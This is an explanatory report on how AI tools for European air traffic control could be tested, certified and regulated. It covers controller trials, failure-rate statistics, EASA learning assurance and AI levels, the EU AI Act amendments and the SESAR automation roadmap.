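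The European project MAHALO examined whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own style. Its software learned from how individual controllers had solved simulated conflicts. It then offered them solutions in their own style, in the typical style of the group, or according to a computed optimum, with varying amounts of explanation. Neither a familiar style nor a fuller explanation consistently persuaded controllers to accept the advice.

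Advice that copies a controller's habits will also copy the bad ones, and it gives the controller no independent check. It could still be useful when a tool is new, since controllers can evaluate a familiar solution more quickly than an unfamiliar one.

ARTIMATION, another European project, compared showing controllers a solution alone, with a heat map, and with a step-by-step account of how the program had reached it. The step-by-step account takes time to follow, so it probably suits training better than resolving a conflict three minutes away. Procter and colleagues found a similar problem with Falcon, which displays its plans for all the relevant aircraft. Controllers valued seeing complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret", while Hawk showed less and was easier to understand.

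The acceptance rate alone is also a poor measure of success. If 90 of every 100 suggestions are good, a controller who accepts all 100 follows 10 bad ones. A controller who accepts 85 good ones and 1 bad one has a lower acceptance rate but is much safer. Experiments should therefore include bad advice and measure how often controllers reject it.

JARVIS, a European project that started in 2023, set out to build digital assistants for pilots, controllers and airports. The controllers' assistant is meant to help resolve conflicts and take over some routine tasks. MAHALO and ARTIMATION used simulators to test how controllers react to advice. Accepting a poor suggestion in a simulator endangers nobody, so controllers may be more cautious with such an assistant when the aircraft are real.

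### What a clean run says about rare events

In trials, AI agents can keep small numbers of simulated aircraft apart. With expert feedback, one agent reached the required standard in three of the four areas tested at the start of a controller's training. No published result shows an agent handling a busy real sector, and the best-documented agents still do not consistently ensure that aircraft will stay safe if no further instruction comes.

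The trials provide much less evidence about rare events. Hawk's two exams lasted three hours in total. If ten aircraft were in the sector at a time, that would be 30 flight hours. Crews over the busiest part of Europe receive one collision avoidance order per 7,250 flight hours. A mediocre agent could easily go three hours without a loss of separation.

Simulation can supply more hours. Bluebird's twin runs a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so 1,000 hours of traffic take 20 hours. But those hours contain only the kinds of events that someone has put into the simulator. The twin can simulate a pilot misunderstanding a clearance, but Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and aircraft straying into controlled airspace to future work. Until those events are added, running the twin for longer would not show how an agent handles them.

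Examiners could insert such events without warning, as airlines do when they test pilots in simulators. Grading would be harder, because an emergency may have several reasonable solutions and even a bad one may keep the aircraft 5 miles apart. The instructors' written reports would be more useful than a count of separation losses, as they were for Hawk.

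## What must an AI system prove before it is given more authority?

A control centre would have to persuade its national authority that traffic would stay safe before it could put an agent such as Hawk in charge of even one task. An exam result would be a small part of the evidence. In the European Union, Regulation 2017/373 requires a safety assessment of any change to a centre's "functional system", meaning its equipment, staff and procedures.

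The centre would first list what could go wrong with the stop-climb program, which would send level-off messages without a controller's approval. The program might level off the wrong aircraft, hold an aircraft level in the path of a third, or send nothing when a climb needed stopping. The centre would then set a limit on how often each failure may happen, estimate how often it will, and add protection wherever the estimate exceeds the limit. It would also choose measurements to check those estimates once the program was in use.

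The regulation requires a documented argument that the limits are right and that the changed system will meet them and continue to meet them. Continued compliance is difficult to show for machine-learning software, because its accuracy depends on future traffic resembling the traffic it was trained on.

The form of this assessment will probably change. EASA plans to propose a simpler version in 2027, with a decision to follow in 2028 (*European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)*, 2026), so a developer who starts now may have to rearrange the evidence halfway through.

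### Judging software by how people built it

Engineers can use records of similar transmitters to estimate how often a radar transmitter will fail. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when it meets a situation its developers handled wrongly, and nobody knows in advance how often that will happen. Aviation regulators therefore judge software largely by how carefully its developers worked, and demand more care where a failure would do more harm.

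The usual guideline for ground systems is ED-109A, called DO-278A in the United States. It has six assurance levels, from AL1 for software whose failure could be catastrophic to AL6 for software that has no effect on safety.

One difference between the levels is how thoroughly developers must test the code. The stop-climb program might send a message only if an aircraft is climbing, another is crossing above it and the data link is working. At AL3, tests have to run every line of code, and one test with all three conditions true would run the line that sends the message. At AL1, developers must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with only one condition false, a different one each time.

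Europe also regulates the equipment. Under Delegated Regulation 2023/1768, EASA must certify equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft or talk to pilots. For much navigation and surveillance equipment, an approved design organisation declares that the design complies. Most other equipment, including flow management software, needs only a statement of compliance from the provider or an approved organisation. Implementing Regulation 2023/1769 covers the approval of those organisations. The stop-climb program would need a certificate, while a European version of SMART would probably need only a statement. EASA intends to amend both regulations in its work on AI.

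### Thirty million hours without a failure

Simply running a program and counting its failures takes far too long when failures are rare. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per hour.

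| Hours without a failure | Time for one system running nonstop | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Hawk's two exams) | 3 hours | 1 per hour |
| 8,760 | 1 year | 1 in 2,900 hours |
| 300,000 | 34 years | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 30 million | 3,400 years | 1 in 10 million hours |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 47 million hours. The test would also reject most programs that narrowly meet the standard. A program twice as safe as required, averaging one failure in 20 million hours, would have only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure.

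One in 10 million is not an extreme requirement in aviation. When ICAO assesses separation minima, it uses a target of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours for each direction in which aircraft could collide. Demonstrating that takes 600 million flight hours, which a sector that always had 12 aircraft in it would need about 5,700 years to accumulate.

Conventional software has the same problem, which Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Regulators accept such software anyway because they have a second kind of evidence, a record of how each requirement became code.

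### Why a neural network can't be traced line by line

Developers of conventional software write down what it must do, divide this into smaller requirements, and link each one to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. An assessor can start from the requirement "never level off an aircraft that is descending" and find the lines of code that meet it. Assessors must also be able to trace code back to a requirement, because code that meets no requirement might do something nobody asked for.

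A neural network breaks these links. A small one might contain 50,000 numbers set by training, none of which is the rule about descending aircraft. The network may obey the rule in every test, but no assessor can point to the part that makes it do so. Test coverage is also much less meaningful. The code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run nearly every line.

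Complete requirements are also hard to write, which is often why developers use machine learning. If they could state exactly how a Boeing 737 climbs in every wind and at every weight, they could program it directly. EASA (2026) noted in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that breaking requirements down step by step may not fully describe what a learned system does.

Once its developers freeze it, a trained network normally produces the same output for the same input, as ACAS X does. But a reviewer can examine the costs and the traffic model used to produce ACAS X's table, whereas with a learned model they have to look for the equivalent choices in the data.

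Some developers avoid the problem by using less machine learning. EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning observed that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules. An assessor could trace Hawk's decision tree using ordinary methods, but Hawk still failed its exam on safety.

### Learning assurance

EASA's substitute for line-by-line tracing is "learning assurance", which moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training. One of the concept paper's use cases is a model that forecasts climb and descent rates. For such a model, the work would go roughly as follows:

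1. The developers define the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which a centre may use the model. It might cover 60 aircraft types above 24,500 feet, with a wind forecast less than six hours old.
2. They collect data that represent this domain and record where the data came from. A million climbs may sound like plenty, but only 30 of them might be by a rare type. They reserve some flights for testing, preferably from different days, because flights on the same day share the same wind and would flatter the model.
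3. They train the model, recording the settings and the version of the data so that others can check the work, and then freeze it.
4. They verify it on the reserved flights, one part of the domain at a time. An average error of 566 feet a minute could hide an error of 1,500 for the rare type. They also change the inputs slightly, for example by shifting a reported height by 25 feet, to make sure the forecast doesn't jump. They repeat the tests on the computer that the centre will use.
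5. The centre monitors the model in service, compares its forecasts with real climbs and watches for flights outside the domain. For those flights, the tool can fall back on the standard performance model.

Monitoring works well for gradual changes. With 400 climbs a day and errors that have a standard deviation of 500 feet a minute, the centre would know the day's average error to within about 25 feet a minute. If airlines started climbing more gently to save fuel and the average error rose by 100 feet a minute, staff could see it within a day. But a fault that affects one climb in a million might not show up for years.

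The second step is probably the hardest to finish. Developers can list aircraft types and wind speeds, but not every condition that might matter. EASA's MLEAP research project worked on methods for judging whether data are complete and representative, and whether a model handles inputs that weren't in its training data.

EASA doesn't intend to allow certified systems to keep learning while they operate. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the agency's proposals, quotes EASA as expecting developers to train offline and introduce each update as a controlled change. A model that changed itself during operation would no longer be the one the assessors had tested. The drawback is that a frozen model keeps making a known mistake until someone approves the correction.

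### Ways to need less proof

Learning assurance provides reasons to trust a model but doesn't produce a failure rate. Developers can make evidence of that rate easier to get by limiting the task, checking the output, simulating more traffic or combining experience from many sites.

Limiting the task helps if it makes failures less harmful. If the worst likely result of a stop-climb error were a conflict that a controller still had minutes to resolve, an authority might tolerate one error in 100,000 hours. Developers could demonstrate that rate with 300,000 error-free hours, which 68 centres running the program in one sector each would collect in six months. This argument depends on the controller noticing the conflict, and the experiments on supervision give reason to doubt that.

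A runtime check is a second, simpler program that examines each output before it takes effect. It might block any message that would level an aircraft off within 1,000 feet of other traffic. If the learned program produces one harmful message in 10,000 and the checker misses one harmful message in 1,000, then one message in 10 million is harmful and gets through. By the same 3/n rule, developers could demonstrate the program's rate with 30,000 harmless messages in a row and the checker's rate by having it catch 3,000 deliberately harmful ones.

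That calculation assumes that the two programs fail independently. If 1% of the harmful messages come from a wrong height that also misleads the checker, about one in every 900,000 messages is harmful and gets through, 11 times as many as with independent failures. The checker also does nothing when the program fails to send a message it should have sent. Even so, a runtime check seems the most useful of these measures, because developers can write the checker as conventional software and trace it line by line.

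Simulation can produce test hours quickly. At the speed of Project Bluebird's digital twin, 1,000 copies running together would simulate 30 million hours in 25 days. But if situations missing from the simulator occur once per 100,000 hours of real traffic, and the program mishandles half of them, it will fail five times per million hours. That is 50 times the limit of one failure per 10 million hours, and running the same simulation for longer would not reveal it.

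Real operation includes situations that nobody thought to simulate. If 68 centres each ran the same program in ten sectors around the clock, they would accumulate 30 million hours of operation in five years. They would all have to keep the same version throughout, because an update could introduce a new fault and make the earlier hours less relevant. Every centre would also share any fault in that version, as the main and backup computers at NATS did in 2023. This evidence can only come from a program already in use, so the program would need to start with a task in which its failures are tolerable.

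### Europe's levels of AI

The amount of evidence EASA expects depends partly on how much the AI does by itself. EASA sorts AI systems into four main levels, three of which have sub-levels. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, describes the sub-levels in the Halldale article. EASA hasn't itself classified the examples in the last column of this table.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
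|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Camera records of turnarounds, kept only for statistics |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Remote tower software that highlights moving objects |
| 1B | Helps a person make a decision | SMART's suggested reroutes |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person, acting automatically under their oversight | A camera-based forecast that rewrites a TOBT unless the handler reverses it |
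| 2B | Collaborates with a person on a shared task | Maastricht's "digital colleague" (simulation only) |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | ARGOS handling simple night traffic (planned) |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and a person can't override it | None |

The same model can change level when an airport changes a setting. A camera system that only stores turnaround times is at Level 0. It moves to Level 1 if it shows the handler a forecast and to Level 2 if it changes the TOBT automatically. A regulator therefore has to approve how the software is used as well as the software itself.

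EASA assesses possible harm separately from the level, so a learned system with full control of baggage belts might need less evidence than one that only advises controllers on separation. EASA also defines AI broadly. A slide in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes search and optimisation methods in the definition, so hand-written systems such as ARGOS may count as AI.

### What European law requires so far

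The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, but these mostly don't apply directly to air traffic control. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but not air traffic. Instead, Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules, which EASA drafts, on AI used as a safety component.

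In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. That is a delay of 16 months for the first group and a year for the second. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

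Another amendment in the same law matters more for aviation than the delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* extends the duty in Article 108 to seven more articles of the main EU aviation regulation. These include the articles under which the Commission makes rules on airports and on controllers' licences and training. The duty covered air traffic management equipment from the start.

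EASA's own rules are still in draft:

| Document | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07, a proposal from November 2025 | General specifications for AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed on 10 March 2026; no final decision |
| Second proposal, planned for 2026 | How the general specifications apply to each part of aviation | Not yet open for comment |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03, from June 2026 | Guidance on Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

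In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA hadn't yet answered the comments on the first proposal. The agency's 2026 plan lists no AI measure among that year's final decisions. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026, but it wasn't on EASA's consultation list as of 1 December.

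The second proposal matters most to a control centre, because it should connect the general specifications to the regulations the centre already has to follow. Until it does, developers can use EASA's concept papers as a guide. EASA says it is already applying the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules don't cover. Early projects can therefore go ahead, but each applicant has to negotiate with EASA without knowing what the final rules will require.

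Only the latest paper, EASA (2026), covers systems like the stop-climb program. It describes Level 3 as opening the way to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA also calls the paper a "vector of exploration", so a manufacturer can't treat it as a list of conditions for approval.

### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Existing methods can handle learned AI much more easily, because each version can go through approval like any other software. The roadmap recommends introducing AI gradually, starting where a failure would do little harm, and working within existing aviation rules. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design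 and use it.

The roadmap sets a general direction but doesn't specify what a system must achieve to be approved. For detailed methods, the FAA and EASA both look to a standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing together, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first edition was meant to cover only models that developers train offline on labelled examples. That scope would cover climb-rate forecasts and image recognition, but it would exclude an agent that learned to control traffic by trial and error.

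EASA described the standard as in progress in March 2024, and Waller's slides still listed the working group as a source for its guidance in November 2025. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work doesn't mention a finished version. A common standard would save manufacturers from preparing two sets of evidence. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA also belonged to the group that helped draft EASA's first proposal, as did Boeing, Thales and Amazon. Companies that build these systems know what developers can realistically test, but they also have an interest in rules their own products can meet.

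### The Master Plan's dates

Europe's plans for air traffic control are more ambitious than its rules. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, part of the European ATM Master Plan, gives controllers a different role at each level of automation:

| Master Plan level | Controller's role | How it works | Target date for Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No new role | Machine learning gradually enters supporting tools | 2030 |
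| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Software shows the feasible options and the controller decides | None given |
| 2 | Director | Software proposes the best solution; the controller can improve it and has the final say | 2035 |
| 3 | Supervisor | The controller chooses which flights or tasks to give the software and can override it | None given |
| 4 | Safeguarder | Software works autonomously within set limits, under supervision | 2045, in certain phases of flight |

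The Master Plan numbers its automation levels differently from EASA. Its level 2 is closest to EASA's Level 1B, because the controller still makes the final decision. At EASA's Level 2, the software can act by itself. Someone who hears that Europe will reach "level 2" by 2035 could easily expect far more automation than the plan promises.

The 2035 target looks feasible as far as the rules are concerned, because EASA's first proposal covers that kind of advice. The 2045 target is much harder to meet. According to Mitchell, EASA doesn't expect any system at its Level 2 or 3A to be approved before 2035, or any at Level 3B before 2050. If so, Europe would have at most ten years to go from the first approvals to routine use.

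Other rules would also have to change in time. In the Master Plan, controller licensing is expected to evolve, but EASA's 2026 plan lists its task on next-generation licensing rules as on hold. Even the rule changes to support new runway collision alerts, which leave the decision with people, aren't due until 2028.

The Master Plan also has a weak point at level 4. When the software detects that it may be about to leave its approved limits, it suggests returning to a lower level, and the controller takes back some of the work. But the software may not detect the limit. Even if it does, the controller may have to take over several aircraft at once, in a situation that is too difficult for the software.

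### What pilots, controllers and industry object to

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It told Halldale that, with today's technology, regulators shouldn't give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position conflicts with EASA's first proposal, which covers Level 2 systems that act under human oversight. EASA has partly addressed this concern by initially limiting how critical an AI system's function may be.

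The ECA also wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as any other system, and it considers "black box" systems unsuitable. If "the same standards" means the same methods, neural networks would be excluded from safety-critical work because nobody can trace them line by line. If it means the same level of safety, developers could use other evidence, and the dispute would be about how much is enough. The ECA gives a good practical reason for caution: an AI system at the edge of its operational domain may produce a made-up answer without alerting the user.

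Controllers' organisations also worry about legal responsibility, and IFATCA wants it clearly defined. EASA suggests regulators ask whether people can realistically perform their role in abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible when advanced automation makes a decision. These are the right questions, but EASA's draft rules don't yet answer them for Level 3. A developer that counts the controller as a safeguard should have to test how well real controllers handle unexpected failures, just as it tests the software.

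Many companies are staying at the lower levels. Mitchell advises training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now. Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September, stresses that the pilot "remains the decision-maker" when using its cockpit assistant. These products are easier to approve, but they produce little evidence about how software performs when it acts alone.

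A more ambitious manufacturer could object that no controller has ever had to work 30 million hours without a mistake to earn a licence. The Master Plan's aim is for automation to handle situations at least as well as when a person is involved, which doesn't require perfection. It would be unreasonable to reject a program that was demonstrably safer than the people doing the job.

Aviation authorities know much more about a new controller than about a new type of program, because decades of work by thousands of similar controllers show how often people make mistakes and how colleagues catch them. A program installed in 680 sectors also has the same fault in all of them, whereas controllers' mistakes vary from person to person.
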